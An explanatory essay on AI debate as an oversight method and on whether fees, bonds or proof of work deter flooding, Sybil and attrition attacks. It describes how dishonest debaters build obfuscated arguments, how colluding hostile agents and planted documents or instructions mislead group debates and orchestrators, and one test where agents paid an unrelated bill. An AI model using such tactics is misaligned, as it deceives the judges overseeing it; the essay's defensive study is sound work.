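# Charging for participation in AI debate: can costs deter flooding, Sybil and attrition attacks?

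## How AI debate works and what it means to charge for taking part

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It addresses a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, so they need a way to recognise good behaviour once the systems know more than the people giving the rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a training process in which two systems debate the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human's judgement. If honest argument wins more often than dishonest argument, training should push the systems towards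 honesty.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and the other debater loses. The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only this one line of objection and reply, and never compares every possible destination. That line can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments because each debater had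 a strong incentive to choose the most damaging move.

A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a billion. If her total is wrong, her count for either the lower or the upper half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about thirty halvings they are arguing over a single number. The judge checks some additions and tests that number for primality. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) generalises this by counting how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect. It proves that, for a very wide class of problems, this count need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. Human time is among the most expensive inputs to debate, so saving it is a large part of the method's appeal, and an attacker would want to destroy that saving.

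The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, each committed to a different label, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a trained classifier that saw only those pixels. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but the correct label won 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels. The setup helped the honest debater, because neither side could lie about a pixel and each could reveal exactly three.

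Later evidence is mixed. In an experiment with 507 human participants, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that a weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of pooling AI judges helped significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains with AI judges, but in only three of five pairings of debaters and judge. It attributes the difference to whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate also has a known theoretical weakness, called obfuscated arguments, in which a debater can sometimes build with little effort a false argument that is hard for its opponent to refute.

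### Group debate

"Debate" can also refer to a different procedure, *group debate*, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a version in which several copies of a language model work towards a common answer over several rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalises a version in which a majority vote after the last round decides the answer.

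Group debate is meant to produce better answers rather than provide supervision, and it has no outside judge. An attacker can therefore win by having more votes or by swaying the models that hold them, whereas a liar in a judged debate must persuade the judge.

### Three attacks

*Flooding* means using up the attention of the judge or the other participants by submitting more contributions than they can process. For example, suppose a debate over whether a software update is safe to install is open to written contributions from anyone. One honest participant posts the line of code that proves the update unsafe, and a dishonest one posts 400 irrelevant observations. If the judge has time to read only 40 contributions and picks them at random, there is about a one in ten chance that the decisive line is among them.

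In a *Sybil attack*, one adversary poses as many independent participants. Suppose five honest models vote that the update is unsafe and one attacker votes that it is safe. The attacker loses five to one, but can register five more accounts and win six to five without making a new argument. The vote count was supposed to measure independent opinion, but six of the votes now come from one attacker.

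An *attrition attack* makes honest participants spend time or resources until they can no longer respond. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues studied such attacks on a network of library archives in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*. Their diagnosis was that if answering a message takes more effort than sending it, an attacker needs only a steady stream of valid-looking messages, and this applies directly to AI debate. Suppose a challenge in the software debate costs a tenth of a cent to generate and ten cents to answer properly. After 50 challenges, the attacker has spent five cents, while an honest debater with a budget of five dollars has run out of money. The judge then sees further challenges go unanswered.

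Giuli and colleagues measure this imbalance with a *cost ratio*, the attackers' total effort divided by the defenders'. In the example it is 0.05 divided by 5, or 0.01. A ratio well below one means that an attacker can exhaust a much richer defender. A ratio above one is reassuring, but an attack may still be worthwhile because the ratio leaves out the value of winning. An attacker who must spend $5,000 to make the defenders spend $5,000 will still do it for a verdict worth $50,000.

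The rules of the original two-player game prevent much of this. They limit the number of statements and allow exactly two debaters. The judge's instructions also let a debater beat an opponent who made several false statements by exposing just one, so making many weak claims gives the other side more chances to win. But Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are roughly equal in strength, which they achieve by having one model play both sides, and attrition works by making them unequal. Flooding and Sybil attacks become serious once a debate admits outsiders, lets the number of contributions vary, or gives weight to how many participants take a side.

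### What a charge can consist of

The oldest way to charge participants is to make them use up a resource. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) defines resource burning as the verifiable consumption of a resource, and surveys schemes that consume computation, storage, radio bandwidth and human effort. CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text or picture puzzles on websites, consume human effort, which by one estimate came to 150,000 hours a day in 2012. They make little sense as a charge on debaters that are AI systems. *Proof of work*, first proposed as a defence against junk email, consumes computation. In a typical design, the recipient issues a fresh random number, and the sender must find further values such that a scrambling function, applied to the whole string, gives an output ending in a required number of zero bits. The sender has no better method than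 trial and error. Each additional zero bit doubles the sender's expected work, but the recipient can always check the result with a single calculation.

A *fee* is simpler because the participant pays money and doesn't get it back. Unlike burned computation, that money can then pay for the judge's time.

A *bond* is a deposit that the participant gets back if its claim survives and loses if the judge finds the claim false. Taking some or all of the deposit is called *slashing*. With a bond, unlike a fee or a puzzle, what the participant gives up depends on the verdict.

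*Enforced waiting* makes a participant sit out a delay before its contribution counts. This slows down a single account, but an attacker with a thousand accounts can have them all wait at the same time.

That last weakness is one case of a more general problem. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) ask how much an adversary must spend to keep up the influence of *s* participants over *T* periods. If the resource is reusable and can move between identities, as capital and computer hardware can, the adversary buys a stock of it once and the cost hardly grows with time. If each identity needs its own supply in each period, the cost grows in proportion to *s* times *T*. For an attacker who wants 100 identities for 50 rounds, a refundable deposit of $10 per identity ties up $1,000, which is reusable in every round as long as nobody slashes it. A fee of $10 per identity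 per round comes to $50,000. Proof of work combines both kinds of cost, since the attacker buys the machines once but pays for electricity every round. A person's attention in real time is at the expensive end of the scale, though Maleki and colleagues concede that attackers can hire people or automate the task.

### Defences that are not prices

A *rate limit* caps how many contributions the judge or a participant will consider in a period, whatever the sender is willing to pay. The statement limit in the 2018 game is one example. The library archives used both rate limits and demands for computational effort, and Giuli and colleagues say that an adversary with ample computing power can meet any such demand. A rate limit, unlike a price, still constrains that adversary. But a cap per account only works if accounts are scarce. If each account may post three statements, an attacker who wants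 to post 300 can open a hundred accounts.

So rate limits depend on *identity checks*, which try to establish that each account belongs to a different participant. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed how hard this is without a trusted authority to certify who is who. The alternative is to test each identity's resources, for instance by setting it a puzzle, which again amounts to charging for participation. He proved two limits on such tests. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. And unless all identities take the test at the same moment, the attacker can present as many as it likes by reusing the same machines to pass under each name in turn.

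### When a charge deters

Let *c* be the charge per contribution, *g* the attacker's expected gain per contribution, and *v* what taking part is worth to an honest participant, also per contribution. A charge does its job only if it meets two conditions:

- *c* is greater than *g*, so that attacking loses money;
- *c* is less than *v*, so that honest participants still come.

If everybody pays the same, both can hold only when *g* is smaller than *v*. This does happen. For example, an attacker who needs 10,000 junk contributions to swing a verdict worth $10 gains a tenth of a cent from each. If an honest contribution is worth five cents to its author, any fee between a tenth of a cent and five cents will deter the attacker but not the honest author.

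If the verdict is instead worth $3,000 to the attacker and everything else stays the same, the attacker gains 30 cents per junk contribution, compared with five cents for the honest participant.

| Uniform charge | Attacker's net gain per contribution | Honest participant's net gain per contribution | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | +26 cents | +1 cent | both |
| 10 cents | +20 cents | −5 cents | only the attacker |
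| 31 cents | −1 cent | −26 cents | nobody |

The ten-cent charge fails both conditions and leaves the debate worse off than no charge at all. No other uniform charge meets both conditions either. Charges are much better at deterring attacks that need many contributions. If ten well-aimed falsehoods would swing the same verdict, each would be worth $300 to the attacker, far more than any fee honest participants could afford.

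Defence becomes harder when it has to be repeated. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) records an old argument, which it calls a folk theorem, that proof of work cannot protect anything. Honest participants must burn some constant fraction of what attackers burn, and the total must exceed the value of what they are defending, or attacking is profitable. The defenders must burn this amount every time, while an attacker can save up for a single attack, so the defenders soon burn more than the thing they are defending is worth. Bitcoin, the digital currency that runs on proof of work, avoids part of this problem by paying its honest participants in new coins, which amounts to raising *v* with a subsidy, but the notes still describe it as "absurdly costly".

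The solution is a charge that costs some participants more than others. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example from game theory. Employers want to hire smart students but cannot tell who is smart. A job is worth 2 to any student. College teaches nothing, but it costs a smart student 1 and a weaker student 3. Smart students attend because they gain 1 overall, and weaker students stay away because they would lose 1, so employers can safely hire graduates. If college cost everyone 1.5, both kinds of student would attend, and if it cost everyone 2.5, neither would. In both cases, employers could not use a degree to tell who was smart.

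For debate, it therefore matters whether the charge falls more heavily on attackers or on honest participants. Proof of work can easily charge honest participants more, because an attacker with specialised hardware can solve the same puzzle for a fraction of what it costs on an ordinary machine. A bond that is forfeited when the judge rejects a contribution can charge attackers more. Suppose the verdict is still worth $3,000 and everyone must post a one-dollar bond per contribution. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of honest contributions and correctly rejects 60% of dishonest ones, the expected charge per contribution is two cents for the honest participant and 60 cents for the attacker. The first is below the five-cent maximum and the second is above the 30-cent minimum, so the bond meets both conditions, which no flat fee could do. But this result depends entirely on the judge's error rates,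 and debate is meant for questions that the judge could not have settled alone.

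## Adversarial agents in group debates between language models

Charging for each seat in a group debate makes it expensive for attackers to outnumber the honest agents, but a persuasive liar needs only one seat to mislead the group. Although none of the experiments described here tested a charge, they recorded how many seats the attackers held and, in some cases, how much text the debates used. This is enough for a rough estimate of what effect a charge would have had.

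### Three hostile agents out of five

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well group debates hold up when an attacker controls some of the agents. The standard group has five agents running OpenAI's gpt-4o, and each revises its answer once. Another copy of the model, called the orchestrator, then reads the five final responses and writes the group's answer. It can judge the responses instead of counting votes. Under a strict majority vote, three attackers giving the same wrong answer would always win.

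The adversarial agents won 28.30% of the time when the orchestrator decided. Liu and colleagues ran 100 question-answering tasks and counted an attack as successful only on tasks the group had answered correctly without one. The published percentages fit a base of about 53 such tasks, so 28.30% would be about 15 wrong answers. With so few tasks, small differences between the figures below may be due to chance.

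| Hostile agents out of five | Success with a shared wrong answer | Success with separately chosen wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Three attackers did much better when they agreed on a target (bottom row), but coordination probably explains only part of the gap. A lone attacker's two success rates also differ, by seven points, even though it has nobody to coordinate with (top row). Liu and colleagues note that the modes of attack also differed in their prompts and in other details.

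The attackers mostly won by influencing the orchestrator rather than by changing honest agents' answers. Among honest agents that began with the correct answer, at most 3.26% switched to a wrong one in any of these set-ups.

The logs for one question, about which film had earned the most worldwide, show how this can happen. Three attackers answered *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents began with the right answer, *Avatar*, then searched their documents again and reported that the evidence was unclear. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the agreement of three agents. In another run of the same question, three hostile agents eventually agreed on *Titanic*, but the honest agents stood by *Avatar*, one of them citing its box-office revenue, and the orchestrator overruled the majority. The number of agents that agreed therefore seems to have mattered most once the honest agents had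 lost confidence. If the 3.26% figure includes only agents that adopted a wrong answer, it leaves out those that merely became unsure. A single question can't establish how often each pattern occurs.

An extra round of debate made little difference to the attack's success rate, which was 26.92% with two rounds and 33.33% with three. The rate fell sharply with better models, to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% (about two of 61 tasks) with GPT-6 Astra. Each test used the same model for the debaters and for the orchestrator that judged them, so the results don't show whether the drop came from better debaters or a better judge.

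An attacker can also mislead the group without hostile agents. When Liu and colleagues planted false documents in the collections that three of the five agents searched, the group gave a wrong answer 60.38% of the time, more than twice the rate for three colluding agents. A single agent working alone did even worse. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator succeeded every time.

Honest agents can also mislead one another. In one test, five agents were asked to update a customer's address, but a planted instruction told them to read an unrelated bill. Two of them initially recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same files updated the address and did nothing else. The low rate of switching on the factual questions therefore doesn't guarantee that honest agents will resist persuasion on other tasks.

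### One hostile agent with an equal output budget

Researchers call the tendency of language models to adopt their peers' answers *conformity*. According to earlier studies summarised in *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025), conformity tends to grow with the number of rounds and of peers who hold the same opinion. Models follow majorities to varying degrees whether or not their first answer was right, and uncertainty seems to be an important trigger.

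Most attacks on group debate combine persuasion with extra agents or extra text. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026) comes close to isolating persuasion. Each group has three agents, at most one of them hostile. The hostile agent commits to a plausible wrong answer and gives brief reasons for it, within the same output limit per round as the other agents. The study measures whether the honest agents' own answers are right, so there is no orchestrator to mislead. Agents give an initial answer and revise it four times, for five rounds in total.

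The largest effect appeared on 262 hard mathematics problems. Two of the agents ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. The third ran either the same model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which acted as an honest agent in some debates and a hostile one in others.

| Third agent | Honest Llama accuracy, first answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
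| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 21.8% |

Considerable harm therefore remains even when all agents contribute the same volume. One hostile agent halved the accuracy of the other two, whereas an honest agent in its place would have raised their accuracy by 27 points.

Nilayam and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. At the first revision, this was 89% in the all-Llama group, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one. This measure understates the harm from the hostile agent because it leaves out how often agents change their answers. The all-Llama agents changed only 12% of their answers, while agents facing the hostile newcomer changed 44%. Changes that ended in a wrong answer therefore made up 11.0% of all answers in the all-Llama group and 39.8% with the hostile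 newcomer.

Stronger models lost less accuracy to a hostile agent. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-4.1 finished at 74.5% with a hostile agent in the group and 74.8% with a third copy of gpt-4.1, so the attacker barely lowered their accuracy. They reached 81.4% with an honest gpt-oss-120b, so the main loss was the help an honest agent would have given them. Very small models on easier arithmetic problems finished at 33.2% with a hostile agent and 40.1% without one. This pattern fits the earlier finding that uncertain models conform more, since gpt-4.1 began with about 76% of its answers right and Llama with about 44%.

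The quality of the attacker's argument made no consistent difference. Nilayam and colleagues compared four kinds of hostile message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, on 100 problems each. Among problems that every honest agent had right at the start, at least one honest agent was wrong by the end in 7.5% of cases with the bare answer and 10.0% with the elaborate derivation, with lower rates for the two kinds in between. However, they ran this comparison on gpt-4.1, where the rate was already 8.7% without any attacker. Repeating it on Llama, where hostile agents did real damage, would be more informative.

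By the same measure, swapping in one honest agent of a different kind appears to protect a group. In an all-Llama group, turning one agent hostile raised the rate of lost answers from 13.6% to 30.8%. Replacing one of the remaining honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 6.1%. On science problems with gpt-4.1 agents, the corresponding rates were 0.4%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Part of this improvement may come from how the study counts lost answers, since the replacement is one of the honest agents it scores. Even so, an operator who can vouch for one good agent of a different kind gets a useful defence for the price of running it.

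Capping the number of rounds might also help. In the Llama experiment, agents gained 27 points from an honest newcomer, 26 of them in the first revision. They lost 22 points to a hostile newcomer, but less than half of that loss came in the first revision. Stopping after that revision would have kept nearly all the benefit and avoided more than half the harm. However, this inference was drawn after the fact from one setting, and the additional rounds in MADBench had no clear effect.

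### Weighting agents by reputation

If agents return for many debates, the group can give less weight to those with poor records. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote at the end of a group debate with a system that weights each agent by its record on earlier tasks and the estimated quality of its current answer. The quality estimate combines agreement among the agents with the output of a small language model trained to recognise wrong answers. A separate detector checks for signs of manipulation, and any agent it flags carries much less weight for at least the next few tasks.

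MiniRep also limits the influence of copies. Suppose that *m* agents run on the same model and would otherwise have equal weight. Together they count for at most

1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1)

times as much as one of them. Three copies count 1.11 times as much as one agent, and by the same formula a hundred would count 2.35 times as much. This makes extra seats nearly worthless without charging for them. But it works only if the system knows which model each agent runs, and an attacker has every reason to lie about that. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information and that each agent keeps its identity from task to task.

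The experiments used groups of ten agents, three of them hostile, drawn from seven models. The agents did not exchange answers, so the experiments tested only the final step of combining them. On 100 competition mathematics problems, attacks reduced the accuracy of an equal vote from 59.25% to 43.75% on average. Three identical votes out of ten can be enough to win when honest agents split among several wrong answers. MiniRep's accuracy fell less, from 66.75% to 61.95%.

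MiniRep's advantage over older reputation systems was smaller. On programming problems, attacks cut the score of equal voting from 79.50% to 51.75%, while MiniRep scored 78.15% under attack. But EigenTrust, a reputation method designed more than twenty years ago for file-sharing networks, scored 77.92%. On a task of labelling emotions in short texts, MiniRep led on one measure and trailed on another. Much of the protection on programming problems seems to come from keeping any reputation records at all.

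A well-known weakness of reputation is that an attacker can behave well until it has earned trust. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers that did honest work for 30 tasks and then attacked on the remaining 70. On programming problems, with a mixture of strong and weak models, this cut the equal vote's score from 83% to between 45% and 48%, while MiniRep stayed at 81% or 82%. MiniRep also evaluated each current answer, so a good record did not guarantee influence.

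Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, proposes a defence that does not depend on long records. Some agents write answers while others score them on five criteria, and the system combines the scores with a kind of median, which limits the effect of a few extreme scores. The design assumes that most writers and most scorers are honest. An attacker who can register agents freely can break that assumption, so such a design would still need a charge or an identity check at registration.

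### What a charge would have changed

Suppose a debate like the one in MADBench charges per seat, and an attacker that buys seats gains $100 if it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Based on the success rates for a shared wrong answer, one seat is worth $14.81 to the attacker on average, two are worth $16.98 in total and three are worth $28.30.

| Price per seat | Attacker's net gain with one seat | With two seats | With three seats |
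|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | +$9.81 | +$6.98 | +$13.30 |
| $10 | +$4.81 | −$3.02 | −$1.70 |
| $15 | −$0.19 | −$13.02 | −$16.70 |

At $5 per seat, the attacker buys three seats. At $10 it buys one, which has about half the success rate of three. It stays away only at about $15, a price that honest participants must also find worth paying. Deterring three hostile seats therefore takes a lower price per seat than deterring one. Better models lower that price further. With GPT-6 Astra, three hostile seats would be worth only $3.28, so any price above $1.10 per seat would make that attack unprofitable. These figures are rough because they rest on a few wrong answers and assume that the group stays at five however many seats the attacker takes.

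The calculation also assumes that attackers pay for their own seats. Liu et al. and Nilayam et al. both model an attacker who takes over agents already in the group, so the agents' owners have paid the charge and the attacker pays nothing. A seat charge also doesn't affect someone who plants false documents for honest agents to find. Cui and Du found that a single compromised agent can simulate several voices, so a charge per registered agent may not cover that attack at all.

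A charge per message would have worked much like a charge per seat, because the protocols fix how often each agent speaks (twice in the standard MADBench debate and five times in the mixed-model study). Hostile and honest agents would have paid the same amount, and the attacker could not have sent fewer messages to save money or more to gain influence. Per-message charges are more useful where participants choose how often to contribute, which none of these experiments allowed.

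Charging by the token, the unit of text that language models read and write, looks even worse. In MADBench, the typical debate with three colluding agents used only 73% as many tokens as the same debate without an attack. Hostile agents in the mixed-model study had no advantage in volume, and at least against gpt-4.1, a wrong answer with no reasoning did about as much harm as one with a long derivation. Honest agents need tokens to show their working, so a token charge could easily cost them more than it costs attackers.

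A seat charge would be more clearly useful for MiniRep, whose records protect the group only while agents keep their identities. If a flagged attacker could return under a new name, it would escape its record, but it would have to pay the charge again each time. The 30 honest tasks in the test of delayed attacks already work a little like such a charge, because the attacker must do useful work before it can do harm.

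Whether a bond works would depend on how well the system can tell attackers from honest participants. On the mathematics problems, MiniRep's detector flagged 34.75% of the answers that attackers had planted, but also 9.42% of the others. In the earlier example, an honest participant could afford an expected charge of five cents per contribution and an attacker would stay away at 30 cents. If the organisers confiscated a bond at every flag, it would have to be below 53 cents to keep the honest participant and above 86 cents to deter the attacker, so no bond would work. On the programming problems, the two limits are even further apart, at about $1.00 and $3.29. Zhang and colleagues designed the detector to reduce an agent's weight, where a false alarm does the group little harm because nine other agents have answered the same question. If the same false alarm took an honest participant's bond,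 those other answers would not make up the loss.

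## Arguments that cost more to refute than to make

An attacker can't add extra participants to a two-sided debate, and a limit on statements stops either side from flooding the other with text. But a dishonest debater can still exhaust its opponent's computing budget with a single short argument if finding the flaw takes much more computation than writing the argument.

### Recursive debate

In *recursive debate*, the debaters split a claim into smaller claims and then argue about only one of them. Suppose Alice, an AI system, has written a large change to a program and claims that it works. The debate proceeds as follows:

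1. Alice lists subclaims that together imply her claim, for example that each of ten functions returns the right values.
2. Bob, her opponent, picks a subclaim that he believes is false.
3. Alice splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob picks again.
4. Once a claim is simple enough for the judge to check directly, the judge checks it. Alice wins if it is true and Bob wins if it is false.

The earlier debate about counting primes was recursive, with two subclaims per round. Bisection games on blockchains narrow disputes about computations in much the same way.

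*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains how much work recursive debate saves. Suppose Alice can reach her answer in 1,000 steps, but each step is a shortcut that would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she explains only that one, for a total of 2,000. This saving depends on Bob knowing which step to pick.

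### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They encountered the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error.

Suppose a number several hundred digits long is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, but Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. She can do this without knowing where the factor is. Bob knows that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, but to identify it he would have to narrow down where the factor lies. Repeating that on smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring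 the number, which takes far more computation than he can do.

Suppose that every false claim splits into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and that Bob can only guess.

| Rounds | Claims Alice states | Claims at the bottom of the full tree | Chance that Bob's guesses lead to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

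Suppose stating a claim costs Alice a tenth of a cent and checking one costs Bob a cent. A three-round argument then costs Alice three cents, but Bob would have to check about 500 of the bottom claims on average to find the false one, which would cost him $5. The ratio of Alice's cost to Bob's is 0.006, and with six rounds it falls to about 0.00001.

The trick doesn't require cryptography. Alice can defend a false statement F by choosing a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claiming both "A" and "A implies F". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims with still only one error.

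An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose Alice is right and supports her answer with 1,000 true claims, while Bob dishonestly insists that there is an error somewhere but says he can't find it. A judge who checked 100 of the claims at random would find no errors. If Alice were lying and one of the 1,000 claims were false, the judge would still miss it 90% of the time.

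Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust the prime-number argument because of its form. In their physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. Two of the honest arguments contained around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument tree written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of the tree.

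### Charging by the claim

Barnes and Christiano's rules already included a charge, called a recursion payment. They had found that a dishonest debater could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question whenever it was allowed to choose the next one. So they made debaters give up a little of their score for the right to choose. If neither debater was willing to give up score, the debate ended. If both were, one was picked at random. This dealt with the stalling but not with obfuscated arguments.

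A money charge per claim would also have trouble deterring these arguments, because Alice pays only for the claims she states, while Bob has to search the whole tree. Going from three rounds to six doubles her bill and makes his search a thousand times longer. Suppose a false verdict is worth $100 to her and she is almost certain to get it with a six-round argument of 60 claims. The charge would have to exceed $1.67 per claim to deter her, and an honest argument of the same length would then also cost more than $100. She could also use only three rounds and 30 claims, since a one in 1,000 chance of being caught would hardly deter her. The charge would then have to exceed $3.33 per claim, which would price out many honest arguments with only 30 claims.

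The charge would work if honest arguments were reliably much shorter than dishonest ones. Sometimes they are, but Barnes and Christiano's physics debates suggest that honest debaters can't count on it. Experts often know an answer from experience or intuition, and their argument becomes long when they break it into steps a layperson can check.

Bonds don't solve the problem either. If Bob guesses at random in a three-round debate, he exposes a lying Alice once in 1,000 debates. Suppose the judge also rejects one true claim in 1,000 by mistake, a far lower error rate than real judges have. An honest Alice would lose her bond once in 1,000 debates and a dishonest one about twice. With the $100 verdict at stake, it would take a bond of around $50,000 to deter the dishonest Alice, and the honest one would lose about $50 per debate on average.

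A cap on the size of the whole tree would be more effective than a charge on the claims Alice states. If the tree can have at most 1,000 claims at the bottom and Bob can check them all, he will find the false one. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. But they also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

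### Writing out every step

One way to protect Bob is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it reduces the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater can win with computation proportional to *T* log *T*, however much computing power the dishonest one has. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer. The theory behind the original 2018 proposal allowed both debaters unlimited computation, so it did little to show whether an honest system with realistic computing limits could win.

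The protocol can handle questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works only if small errors in such probabilities can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. Even then, the "constant" number of judgements can be in the millions, according to the published formula, when the conclusion can shift by as much as the individual probabilities do. However, proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such numbers small.

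For attrition, the main benefit is that Alice can no longer hide a million claims behind the 60 she has stated. She must write out every step that Bob would need to check, so they do roughly similar amounts of work and the cost ratio is much closer to one. The drawback is that an honest Alice must write out every step too, which in the earlier example means a million steps instead of 2,000. For some problems, the full explanation may be too long for any AI system to produce.

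Length burdens the judge much less. *Debate is efficient with your time* analyses a protocol in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one he disputes. If the computation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. So charging by length to save the judge's time would make little sense in a debate like this.

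### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that keeps recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice becomes the *prover*, who makes an argument, and Bob becomes the *estimator*, who says how likely each part of it is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a revised version that corrects an error in the original main theorem. It works like this:

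1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they are related. He can say, for instance, that exactly one is false.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite. She gets nothing if she said "about right".
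5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. For example, if Bob first says that a claim is 90% likely but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%, Alice gains 0.3 times the stake for that round if she said "too high". Alice can also receive a small reward at the start, and she is more likely to get it the more Bob agrees with her answer.

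Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false, which implies that her main claim is false, and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to bet against one of his 90% figures. If she says a figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even on average if she says it is too high. She can expect to profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

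This puts honest provers at risk, because Bob could express vague doubts about a good argument. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Suppose three studies support a claim and any two would be enough. The conclusion changes only if at least two studies are wrong, and ρ is 1.5. If an argument depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

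The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob keeps giving false probabilities, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge, and the growing stakes ensure that an honest Alice then wins back more than she lost earlier. With *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees two things:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
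- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error η.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, and training rewards her for it much sooner than it would if Bob picked subclaims at random. With three subclaims per claim and six levels, random picking would find a single flaw once in 729 debates. If ρ is 1.5, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 11 debates to give a useful signal.

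Bob's computation is only loosely "comparable" to Alice's, because the bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice must split claims into only a few parts at a time. The bound also grows as 1/η². The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers. Nobody has these in a real debate, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

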